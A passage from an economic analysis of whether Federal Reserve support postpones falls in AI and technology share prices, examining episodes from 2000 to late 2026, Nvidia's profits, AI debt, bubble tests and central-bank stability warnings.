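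The episode also does not fit the postponement claim well. Nvidia's shares had been falling partly because the company had lost its leader, and his return removed that cause. They still opened 31 per cent below their October record. AI shares were falling more widely, and the president's intervention did not end that fall. Investors who rely on such help also depend on who holds power in Washington. Huamani and Madhani report that on the day Huang returned, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to investigate any wrongdoing by Huang, other Nvidia executives and the administration.

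## What happened to technology shares when support was cut or failed

After the Fed began cutting interest rates in January 2001, American technology shares lost more than half of their remaining value. From 2023 to 2025 they more than doubled, although rates were fairly high and the Fed was shrinking its balance sheet. Only the drop in 2022, when the Fed raised rates quickly and let shares fall, looks roughly consistent with the postponement claim.

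The table gives the main figures for five episodes.

| Period | Policy rate | Fed total assets ($ trillion) | Nasdaq | Profits of S&P 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000–October 2002 | 5.75%, up to 6.5%, then 1.75% | 0.6 to 0.7 | −78% | Almost halved |
| November 2021–December 2022 | 0–0.25% to 4.25–4.5% | 8.7 to 8.6 | −36% | Little changed |
| 10–31 March 2023 | 4.5–4.75% to 4.75–5% | 8.3 to 8.7 | +10% | Little changed |
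| December 2022–December 2025 | 4.25–4.5%, up to 5.25–5.5%, then 3.5–3.75% | 8.6 to 6.6 | +122% | Up about a quarter |
| 6 October–4 December 2026 | 3.75–4% | About 6.8 | −12% | Still growing |

### 2000 to 2002: eleven rate cuts in a year

Technology shares fell further in the months after the Fed began cutting interest rates in January 2001, which is not what we would expect if support shortens falls. The Nasdaq peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and had already lost 55 per cent when the Fed made its first cut, an unscheduled half-point, on 3 January 2001. The index rose 14 per cent that day, its largest daily gain ever, but three months later it was 28 per cent lower than before the cut.

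The Fed cut rates ten more times in 2001. Between April 2001 and January 2002 the Nasdaq twice rose more than 40 per cent from a low, and both times it then lost the whole gain. Krugman recalls that people at the time credited such rallies to the rate cuts and the prospect of more. The index reached its lowest point, 1,114, on 9 October 2002, less than half its level before the Fed began cutting rates.

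The ten-year Treasury yield also fell, from about 6.4 per cent at the peak of the market to about 3.6 per cent at the bottom. If a one-point fall lasting ten years adds 9 per cent to share prices, as in the earlier estimate, lower yields should have raised prices by about a quarter. Other factors, mainly worse prospects for profits and less appetite for risk, must then have lowered prices by more than 80 per cent.

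Cisco sold the equipment that carried internet traffic during the dot-com boom, much as Nvidia now sells the chips that run AI. It earned $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year but lost $1 billion in the next, because customers that had borrowed to build networks stopped buying, and lower interest rates could not bring back their orders. Cisco's shares fell by almost 90 per cent.

In 2000 investors had misjudged how much technology companies would earn, and the Fed's rate cuts of nearly five percentage points did not protect them from that mistake. The cuts may well have helped other companies, since the recession of 2001 was short and mild. A defender of the postponement claim can reply that the Fed started late and did not buy bonds on a large scale, and that shares might have fallen further without the cuts.

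### 2022: a large fall without a rescue

The claim also implies that shares should fall further when no help comes. In 2022 the Fed gave none. Inflation had reached 9 per cent by June, and the Fed raised its interest rate by three-quarters of a point at four meetings in a row while shares were falling. On 26 August Powell warned that bringing inflation down would cause "some pain" for households and businesses, and the Nasdaq dropped almost 4 per cent. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said afterwards that he was happy with investors' reaction to the speech because it showed they now took the Fed's resolve seriously.

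The Nasdaq fell 36 per cent over the thirteen months from November 2021 to December 2022. In the crash of early 2020, when support arrived within weeks, it fell 30 per cent and recovered the loss by June. The postponement claim predicts the longer and slightly deeper fall of 2022, but a fall caused by rising interest rates would normally last as long as rates kept rising anyway.

Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen found that higher real yields account for most of the fall in the wider market, but technology companies also had problems of their own. Meta's shares lost 64 per cent during 2022, and its profit fell by 41 per cent. Microsoft's profit fell by only about 5 per cent, so the 29 per cent fall in its shares is the better guide to the effect of interest rates that year.

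The same figures can be used to test whether the 2020 rescue only postponed a larger fall. If it did, withdrawing the support should have exposed the loss. At its lowest point in December 2022, the Nasdaq had lost almost all its gains since just before the pandemic, but it was still 4 per cent above its February 2020 peak and almost 50 per cent above its March 2020 low. The 2021 boom therefore depended heavily on very low rates, which supports the level claim, but the losses that the 2020 rescue prevented did not return. However, technology companies had grown in the meantime, and the fall might have been larger if their profits had not changed.

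### March 2023: the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of thousands of young technology companies. It had invested much of that money in long-term bonds, which lost value as the Fed raised rates. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March.

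Federal insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. On Sunday the Treasury, the Fed and the deposit insurer promised to repay all deposits. The bank's shareholders got nothing. The Fed also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against the face value of their government and mortgage bonds. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that had fallen to $85, so it no longer had to sell the bond at a loss when customers withdrew money.

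The Fed's total assets grew by about $390 billion in two weeks, undoing almost two-thirds of the tightening since the previous spring. The Nasdaq gained 10 per cent by the end of March and 35 per cent by the end of the year. Many commentators concluded that the Fed had ended the bear market with a hidden round of quantitative easing.

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the bank rescue of March 2023 lifted technology shares. The Nasdaq had reached its low on 28 December 2022 and risen almost 20 per cent by early February, before anybody expected a rescue. Most of the new Fed money was short-term lending to banks and to the temporary banks that the deposit insurer set up to replace failed ones. By the end of June, the Fed's total assets had fallen back to their earlier level, but the Nasdaq was 24 per cent higher than on the day Silicon Valley Bank failed. The shares of regional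 banks, the main intended beneficiaries, lost about a third of their value between early March and mid-May.

Expectations of lower interest rates better explain the first few weeks. The two-year Treasury yield fell by a percentage point in three trading days because investors thought the Fed would have to stop tightening. But the Fed raised its rate in March, May and July, and by October the two-year yield was higher than before the crisis. Even then, the Nasdaq was 13 per cent above its 10 March level.

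On 24 May Nvidia forecast $11 billion of sales for the coming quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion, and its shares rose 24 per cent the next day. News about demand for AI chips can explain why chip companies gained and regional banks did not.

The rescue may still have mattered a great deal to technology companies, because without it many start-ups could not have paid their staff that week and other banks might have failed. It prevented a panic but did not lift the market for long. The Bank of England had acted similarly in the autumn of 2022, when it bought £19 billion of government bonds to halt forced selling by pension funds, sold them within months and kept raising interest rates. This kind of help has limited value for AI investors, since officials can repair the banking system or the bond market without supporting share prices.

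### 2023 to 2025: rising AI shares and a shrinking balance sheet

The Nasdaq rose 122 per cent from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, even though the Fed shrank its balance sheet by about $2 trillion over the same period. For fourteen months of that period the Fed also held its rate at 5.25 to 5.5 per cent, the highest in more than twenty years. This does not fit a simple liquidity account, in which share prices follow the amount of money the central bank supplies.

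Much of the rise in AI share prices reflected higher profits. Nvidia earned $4.4 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $72.9 billion two years later, about seventeen times as much. Its share price rose ninefold in 2023 and 2024, so investors were paying less for each dollar of profit. Nvidia's profit in 2022 was unusually low, and its later profits depended on customers' spending, which may not last. But investors who overpay for those profits are misjudging AI, and they could do so whether or not the Fed supported markets.

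Supporters of the liquidity account can reasonably reply that other forms of support offset the tightening. The government ran deficits of around 6 per cent of national output, very large for a time of low unemployment, and borrowed much of the money through short-term Treasury bills. At the end of 2022, money-market funds, which invest people's cash in very safe short-term loans, had about $2.5 trillion invested overnight at the Fed. They withdrew most of it to buy the bills, the government spent the proceeds, and the money ended up in ordinary bank accounts. As a result, banks' own deposits at the Fed were a little over $3 trillion in December 2024, about the same as two years earlier, even though the Fed's total assets had fallen by $1.7 trillion.

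Investors also looked ahead to rate cuts. In December 2023 the Fed's policymakers forecast three cuts for 2024. The ten-year yield fell from 5 per cent in October to 3.9 per cent at the end of December, while the Nasdaq gained 19 per cent.

This explains why the tightening hurt less than the Fed's total assets suggest, and it may account for that one rally, but it does not explain three years of gains. At the start of 2024 investors expected about six rate cuts that year. By April they expected one or two, and the Nasdaq had risen anyway. The ten-year yield was slightly higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022. The Nasdaq gained 20 per cent in 2025, even though by the end of that year the money-market funds had used up their cash at the Fed and banks' deposits there were falling.

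Deficits raise the profits of companies in general. Including dividends, the S&P 500 gained 26 per cent in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2024. A version of the index that gives every company the same weight gained 14 and 13 per cent, because the largest technology companies did much better than the rest. Generous fiscal policy might explain part of the 14 per cent, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between the two indexes.

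The one steep fall in these years came between mid-December 2024 and 8 April 2025, when the Nasdaq lost 24 per cent, almost half of it in the four trading days after President Trump announced very high tariffs. On 9 April he suspended many of them for ninety days, and the index rose 12 per cent. The Fed didn't cut its rate until September. The suspension ended the fall, but it removed a danger that the government itself had created a week earlier, so the episode doesn't show that Washington protects shareholders.

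### 2026: a rate rise and a falling market

The Fed raised rates by a quarter point in September 2026, its first rise since 2023. The vote was unanimous, and 12 of the 18 top officials expected another rise before the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). Inflation was still above target, at about 3.6 per cent in August on the Fed's target measure, and had picked up again when the war with Iran made energy more expensive.

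Until then, low or falling interest rates had not driven the rise in share prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting, yet share prices had edged higher. The manager of the Fed's market operations told the committee that higher actual and expected profits explained all of that year's rise in share prices, and that price-earnings ratios had fallen. Those expectations could still be wrong, as analysts' forecasts were in 2000.

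The Nasdaq reached its record of about 27,600 on 6 October and was 6 per cent lower by late October. On 28 October the FOMC kept the policy rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, but two members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, voted for another quarter-point rise. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that consumer prices had risen 3.7 per cent in the year to September and that traders saw a 78 per cent chance of a rate rise in December.

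In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh described the recent market volatility as unsurprising. He said borrowing had become harder for some businesses, much as the Fed would expect, and investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning". Overall financial conditions were tighter, he said, but he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight".

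*美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, summarises the Fed's October minutes. Almost all the policymakers discussed the risks if AI investment disappointed investors, and many considered the effects of a fall in AI asset prices. Most pointed to the rapid growth of AI debt, much of it in complex and opaque forms. The Fed's staff warned that off-balance-sheet leases and circular deals among AI companies could magnify losses. Yet almost all the policymakers thought further rate rises would probably be appropriate. Many also saw data-centre building as a source of inflation, so a slowdown in AI spending would remove one of the Fed's problems.

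These minutes could be read as showing a faint Fed put. Many of those who favoured waiting wanted to see whether demand for AI investment would last and how financing conditions would change. But they were weighing whether to raise rates then or a few weeks later, and nobody seems to have argued for a cut.

The fall continued on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, when the Nasdaq lost 5.5 per cent and closed at 24,315 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). On 20 November it lost the last of its gains for 2026 and stood about 16 per cent below its record. Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia on 23 November brought a short respite, but two days later the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies in the index, dropped more than 4 per cent. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, 12 per cent below its record and 4 per cent above its level at the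 start of the year.

The Fed's next rate decision is due on 9 December. Futures prices imply about a 95 per cent chance of a quarter-point rise, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). As in 2022, the Fed would be raising rates to curb high inflation while technology shares were falling. The current decline is two months old and so far only a third as deep as the one in 2022, so it is too early to tell how far AI shares would fall without support.

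### How much of the 2026 fall came from interest rates

Investors gave several reasons for selling, including higher interest rates. The main new reason on 5 November was that the Democrats' victories in the midterms had made it more likely that governments would halt data-centre construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that such pauses could endanger about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. Investors also doubted that spending on AI would pay off and worried that smaller companies could no longer raise money.

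International Business Times' *From Nvidia To Amazon, Tech Giants Face Stunning Reversal* (2026) reports that the fall in technology shares on 20 November was blamed on high valuations and the growing likelihood of a rate rise. On 4 December the news was that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Nvidia, which lost 7.8 per cent, had its own difficulties, including a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

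If higher interest rates had caused share prices to fall on a given day, bond yields should have risen that day. On 5 November the ten-year yield fell from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent. On 4 December it fell from 5.08 to 5.02 per cent, after a report that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, and traders reduced the number of rate rises they expected in 2027 from three to two. By the earlier estimates, a fall of 0.06 percentage points in yields should have raised share prices by half a per cent to 1 per cent. Investors moving from shares into bonds may have pushed yields down, so the lower yields were probably partly a result of the falls in share prices. They still rule out a jump in yields as the cause of those falls.

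Other companies' share prices support the same conclusion. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that an hour before the close on 4 December, more S&P 500 stocks were rising than falling. Homebuilders, whose customers depend on cheap mortgages, gained as yields fell. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12 per cent. On 5 November the chipmaker AMD lost 17 per cent and Nvidia 9 per cent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 per cent. Prices should move this way when investors expect fewer data centres. A rise in the discount rate would have spread the losses more evenly.

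The timing of the whole decline also fits poorly with an explanation based on interest rates. Long-term Treasury yields reached their highest level in decades on 7 October, the day after the Nasdaq's record. They then fell by almost a quarter of a percentage point as the chance of an October rate rise faded, according to *百名经济学家全转鹰* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Nasdaq lost 12 per cent between 6 October and 5 November, while long-term yields were mostly falling from their peak. Over the following month, the ten-year yield rose by 0.18 percentage points and the Nasdaq, after large swings, ended almost unchanged.

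Investors may have reacted late to the earlier rise in yields. Suppose they ignored the whole 0.35-point rise between the July and September meetings, then reacted to it all at once in the autumn. Share prices would have fallen by about 3 per cent if investors expected the higher yields to last ten years, and by about 6 per cent if they expected them to last for ever. That is a quarter to a half of the Nasdaq's fall, but the assumption was chosen to make interest rates look as important as possible. A more realistic estimate of the direct effect is close to zero.

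Interest rates may have played a larger part in an earlier drop in 2026. The Nasdaq lost 4.2 per cent on 5 June after the government reported 172,000 new jobs in May, more than forecast, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026). Strong employment figures can lower share prices by making a rate rise more likely. If the Nasdaq were as sensitive to yields as the fastest-growing companies in Gormsen and Lazarus's study, a lasting rise of 0.12 percentage points would explain the drop. If it were only as sensitive as the whole market, yields would have to rise by at least a quarter of a point, a very large move for one day. Strong employment figures hurt AI shares in June, but weak ones did not help them in December, which suggests that investors' main worry had moved from interest rates to AI revenue.

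Tighter policy can hurt AI companies even when Treasury yields don't move, because lenders may become nervous and charge them more. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 9 per cent to build data centres that earn 10 per cent a year. It makes $100 million a year. If its lenders charge 11 per cent when the loan comes up for renewal, it loses $100 million a year instead, so a slight rise in the cost of credit can make its shares collapse.

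Something similar happened to the "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI computing power. Reuters found that CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in the month after the Nasdaq's record, and that the cost of insuring against a CoreWeave default had reached a new high. Their financing troubles began when American interest rates rose late in the summer. The Fed's tightening was therefore partly to blame for the fall in the most indebted AI companies, though lenders would have been less nervous if demand for AI had looked more certain. Hyperscalers, which fund much of their investment from their own profits, suffered far less.

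### The crash in Chinese AI shares

Chinese AI shares fell earlier and much further. The STAR 50, an index of leading AI and chip companies in mainland China, rose about 75 per cent between April and June 2026, then lost 40 per cent in less than four months. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, puts the loss at about $480 billion. It identifies no single trigger, but traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres.

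*Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reports that shares in the chip designers Hygon and Cambricon slid even though their revenue and profit were growing strongly. The problem was how much investors had paid relative to profits. At its peak the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times the past year's profits, and after the crash it still traded at about 100 times, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. If profits did not grow, the STAR 50 would have to fall another 70 per cent to reach the Nasdaq 100's ratio.

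Chinese authorities had tried to prevent such a boom because they wanted a "slow bull" market, with steady gains that would persuade households to put their savings into shares. They restricted borrowing and high-frequency trading, and state-backed investors sold shares during rallies to hold prices down. This was the opposite of the Fed put, since the state was trying to limit rises instead of falls. The STAR 50 still rose 75 per cent in three months, so the policy was either too weak or aimed at the wrong shares.

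The comparison does not support the postponement claim. The American market fell 12 per cent and the Chinese one 40, but the Fed had been raising rates and rescued nobody. The Chinese market fell further because its shares had been far more expensive and small investors, who dominate trading in China, had bought many of them soon after they were first listed.

China's earlier crash, in 2015, is a better test of what support can do. After the Shanghai market had fallen by about a third in less than four weeks, state-backed funds bought shares on a huge scale and the authorities stopped large shareholders from selling. Prices steadied and partly recovered, but the official buying postponed further falls only briefly. Six weeks later prices were falling again, and by late August the market was well below the level at which the state had stepped in.

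The 2026 boom also illustrates the masking claim on a small scale. Chen Wensheng, who owns a business in the southern province of Hainan, told Reuters that he had joined the rally because he felt there was official backing for companies such as the robot maker Unitree, whose investors included state-backed funds. He took the state's promise to develop the robot industry as a reason to feel safe about the shares. Unitree's shares halved within about three months of their first day of trading.

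## How to judge whether AI share gains will last

Higher profits explain all of the rise in Nvidia's share price since the end of 2022 and about three-quarters of the rise in the Nasdaq. Whether the gains last therefore depends mostly on whether the profits last, and some of those profits come from customers who are borrowing heavily. If profits fell sharply, the Fed could probably cut interest rates eventually, but even a large cut would restore only part of the loss.

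### Profits and price-earnings ratios since 2022

A share price equals profit per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio. If profit per share doubles and the ratio rises by half, the price triples. The gains of 100 and 50 per cent don't add up to the total gain of 200 per cent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 2 and 1.5 are 0.69 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3.

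Nvidia's shares cost $14.61 at the end of 2022, adjusted for a later share split, and $165.57 when trading opened on 23 November 2026. The company earned 17 cents a share in the year to January 2023 and $4.90 in the year to January 2026. The $4.90 figure is already out of date because profits have grown so quickly since then. Xinhua reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the latest quarter, or about $10.70 a share at an annual rate. The table uses both the $4.90 and $10.70 figures.

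The table's Nasdaq figures compare the end of 2022 with 4 December 2026. The price-earnings ratio is for the closely related Nasdaq 100, and it rose from about 24 to about 30.

| | Nvidia, latest quarter's profit at an annual rate | Nvidia, last full year's profit | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price divided by starting price | 11.3 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| Logarithm of the price gain | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.84 |
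| Part from profits | 4.12 | 3.34 | 0.62 |
| Part from the price-earnings ratio | −1.69 | −0.91 | 0.22 |

Nvidia's price-earnings ratio fell from 84 to about 15 on the latest profits, or to 34 on those of the last full year. The starting ratio was unusually high because profits were depressed in 2022. But even measured from the higher profits of the year before, profits grew more than the share price.

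Lower interest rates and faith in a rescue both raise share prices mainly by raising the price-earnings ratio. Nvidia's ratio fell, so they can't have produced its gain in this way. At most, they kept the ratio from falling further. They could have contributed to the Nasdaq's higher ratio, but the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 3.9 to 5 per cent over the same period. By the earlier estimates, a lasting rise of that size would lower share prices by 10 to 20 per cent. Greater hopes for growth or a smaller equity risk premium must have more than offset that effect, and only a smaller premium would fit the masking claim.

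### Whether the bubble is in the profits

A low price-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the profits will continue. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 of chips that cost $30 to make and has $10 of fixed costs, so it earns $60. A fifth of its sales go to customers who pay with borrowed money. If their lenders stop lending, sales fall to $80 and profit to $46, a drop of 23 per cent. A share price of 15 times the original profit is almost 20 times the profit the company can earn without the loans.

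AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing far more than they did in 2023. The Fed's November report on financial stability found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 第一财经. Such borrowing made up about 31 per cent of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent. The debt total leaves out some private loans, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. The Bank of England counts only the hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, so its figure is smaller. It expects these bonds to exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's amount (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

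Companies have also made promises that don't count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies have grown faster than their debt and now total $3 trillion. The same companies have a little over $800 billion of ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that these promises could magnify losses and that complex financing makes it harder to see who would bear those losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

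Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the $3 trillion total from the seven companies' accounts and found that most of it was their own future rent and equipment orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4 per cent. The total is the most the companies could have to pay, and it does not discount payments due many years from now.

But those guarantees could be expensive just when chipmakers are losing sales. Nvidia's largest, for a data-centre campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion, or about five months of its current profits, if a tenant fails to pay. That maximum shrinks over twenty years. Chipmakers also often guarantee the future value of chips that customers have pledged to lenders. If a customer fails, the chipmaker may lose future sales and also have to pay the customer's lenders.

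Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that the danger grows when companies justify AI spending by expecting sales to customers who themselves depend on more AI spending. They also warn that customers may order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage, then cut back when supply improves. Their test of whether the spending can pay for itself is

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + (cost of capital × money invested)

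Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, costs $50 billion a year to run and has a cost of capital of 8 per cent, it must bring in about $264 billion in its first year, or $366 billion if it lasts only three years. Raising the cost of capital by one percentage point adds less than $8 billion. OpenAI's sales are running at about $50 billion a year. But businesses also pay for AI through cloud services and software, and companies that use AI to improve their own products may earn the money back in other ways.

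Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so the three-year case is too harsh for the spending as a whole. Hyperscalers have also paid for much of their building with cash, at least until this year, which makes them safer than the telecoms companies that borrowed to build networks in the 1990s. The official figures don't show how much of Nvidia's profit depends on borrowed money. But if AI borrowing keeps growing faster than AI revenue, we should expect more of that profit to disappear when lenders become cautious.

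### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of share prices, without estimating what a company is worth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, did this for twelve large technology and chip companies, using daily prices. In its simplest form, their equation is

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + random change

If δ equals 1, the price moves randomly, with no tendency to speed up. If δ is greater than 1, rises lead to further rises and the price grows explosively. Sarkar and Wells estimated δ over a period that started on a fixed date and grew by one day at a time. Their score is the number of days multiplied by (δ − 1), and a bubble begins when the score stays above a threshold for at least two months. The threshold is a tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of days. After 500 days, for example, a δ of 1.002 gives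 a score of 1, above the threshold of 0.62.

Older versions of the test assume that price volatility is constant, so a rise in volatility can produce a false sign of a bubble. When Sarkar and Wells applied an older version to the same companies, it found bubbles in almost all of them. Their own version allows volatility to change. It was also better at detecting artificial bubbles in most of their simulations, picking up the start in 64 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 53 to 96 per cent for the older test.

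They found that shares in three companies were still in bubbles in the spring of 2026. The bubble in the chip manufacturer TSMC began in September 2025, and those in Alphabet and the memory-chip maker Micron began in October 2025. Nvidia had an earlier bubble, dated November 2023 to September 2024 in their text and January to August 2024 in their charts. They found no lasting bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, and none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. By contrast, the whole Nasdaq was in a bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

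These results are hard to use for deciding when to sell. The Nasdaq's lowest point after the dot-com crash was about a third higher than its level in April 1995, when the bubble supposedly began. The test dated the end of that bubble six months after prices peaked. Nvidia's share price reached $147 in November 2024, after its bubble had supposedly ended. The end dates are also difficult to trust because the method's threshold for an ending is five times its threshold for a beginning, so the same score can be high enough to mark a bubble's start and low enough to mark its end.

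The test also can't tell a bubble from rapid growth in profits. If a company's profits and share price both rose smoothly by 30 per cent a year, its score after 1,000 trading days would be about 1.04, above the threshold of 0.69. Wang and Chen make the same general point, and recommend applying such tests to valuation ratios as well as prices. Nvidia's price-earnings ratio has fallen steeply since 2022, so a test of that ratio over the whole period would probably not find a bubble.

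Wang and Chen review methods and propose a way to combine them, but make no new estimates. They would compare prices with estimates of companies' worth, look for explosive growth, measure publicity and share sales, and check whether investment is paying for itself. One method, which Sornette helped to develop, looks for prices that rise ever faster while swinging at ever shorter intervals. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They are most worried about highly valued private AI developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres, and least worried about the leading suppliers of equipment.

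That conclusion is sensible, but it rests on their reading of other people's evidence. They also cite Greenwood, Shleifer and You, who found that a crash is more likely after a steep rise in an industry's shares, but average returns are not necessarily lower. An investor may therefore be right to worry about a crash and still lose money by selling early.

None of these tests identifies a cause. The timing of the bubbles doesn't consistently support the level claim. Those in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began around the time the Fed resumed cutting rates in September 2025, after a nine-month pause, but Nvidia's began while the Fed's rate was at its peak and its balance sheet was shrinking. If easy money were the main cause, we would also expect a bubble in the whole index, as in the 1990s.

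### Warnings from central banks

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England both consider AI a serious risk to the financial system, but they don't attribute it to their own support for markets. The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, described share prices as high compared with profits and the equity risk premium as far below its historical average. In November the Fed again found high valuations and a low premium, although rising profit forecasts had brought down the ratio of share prices to expected profits. It attributed the high valuations partly to enthusiasm for AI.

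If the masking claim is right, the equity risk premium should be low. The Fed's usual estimate subtracts the real yield on Treasury bonds from expected profits as a percentage of the share price. If shares cost 20 times expected profits, those profits are 5 per cent of the price, and with a real yield of 2.5 per cent the estimated premium is 2.5 per cent. This method leaves out growth after the next year, so it can understate the premium on shares with excellent prospects. It can also overstate the premium, making shares look safer than they are. If the profit forecasts in this example are a quarter too high, the true premium is 1.5 per cent.

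Concentration adds to the danger. The Magnificent 7 were worth $20.5 trillion in March 2026, about a third of the value of the S&P 500, according to Sarkar and Wells. A fund that tracks the index is making a large bet on AI, even if its investors don't want to. The Fed also found that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since its data began in 2013. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing advanced computing.

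*美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of respondents to the Fed's autumn survey named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring. Their concerns included AI-driven cyberattacks as well as share prices and complex loans. Investors who name a danger may still underestimate it, but these answers don't suggest that they have stopped worrying because they expect a rescue.

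The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This is close to the sum of the Fed's figures for debt and other commitments, though the two central banks may not count the same companies. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the main dangers were that markets might overvalue the returns on AI, profits might arrive late or the public might lose trust (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)).

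The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank had given similar warnings in late 2025. Both pointed to stretched valuations and the market's dependence on a few large American companies, and both focused on what would happen if prices fell.

These reports don't discuss official support, but that is only weak evidence against the masking claim. Central banks write them to find weaknesses in the financial system, but have little reason to blame themselves. Warsh was willing to blame central banks before he became the Fed's chair. The Bank of England does discuss one link between AI and interest rates, but in the other direction. Like Horwich, it suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real rates.

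### Whether another rescue is possible

A rescue would have greater drawbacks now than when the Fed changed course in 2016 and 2019, because inflation is high. The table gives approximate figures for each period. Public debt means US government debt held by investors, as a percentage of yearly national output.

| | Early 2016 | January 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 0.25–0.5% | 2.25–2.5% | 3.75–4% |
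| Inflation on the Fed's target measure | 1% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5% |
| Public debt | 76% | 78% | 100% |

The Fed could now cut its rate by almost four points before reaching zero, whereas in early 2016 it could barely have cut at all. But inflation is 3.6 per cent, and the policy rate is only slightly above that. The Fed used to cut by about 1.3 points in the year after a 10 per cent fall in shares. A cut of that size today would take the rate well below inflation while prices were still rising much faster than the Fed wants.

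Investors might also respond to a cut by demanding higher long-term yields. The Fed cut its rate by a full point between September and December 2024, yet the ten-year yield rose from about 3.6 to 4.6 per cent. The economy was growing well at the time, and long-term yields would be more likely to fall in a slump. But the episode shows that the Fed can't be sure of lowering long-term rates, which matter most for the value of distant profits.

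People who expect another rescue can reply that a severe fall in AI shares would itself lower inflation. McKay estimates that share gains have been raising consumer spending by as much as 1 per cent of national output, and consumers would cut back if they lost those gains. If AI investment halved as well, demand could fall by as much as another 1 per cent of output, though foreign chip factories would bear part of that loss. Data centres would also stop competing with other buyers for electricity, equipment and builders.

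The crisis of 2008 supports this view, because high inflation that summer didn't stop a rescue in the autumn. American consumer prices were 5.6 per cent higher in July than a year earlier, but by December inflation was close to zero and the Fed had cut its rate from 2 per cent to almost nothing. The bear market of 1973 and 1974 is a warning against relying on such a rescue. Higher oil prices helped push inflation above 10 per cent, and the Fed kept raising rates until the summer of 1974 while shares were losing almost half their value.

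The outcome would depend on why inflation was high. Weaker demand for data centres would do little to lower the energy prices that rose after the war with Iran. Inflation also usually responds slowly to a weaker economy unless commodity prices collapse, as they did in 2008. The Fed can act before inflation has fallen if it expects unemployment to rise sharply, but share prices would first have to fall far enough to cause that rise. The Fed may still step in to support share prices, but only after a much larger fall than in 2016 or 2019.

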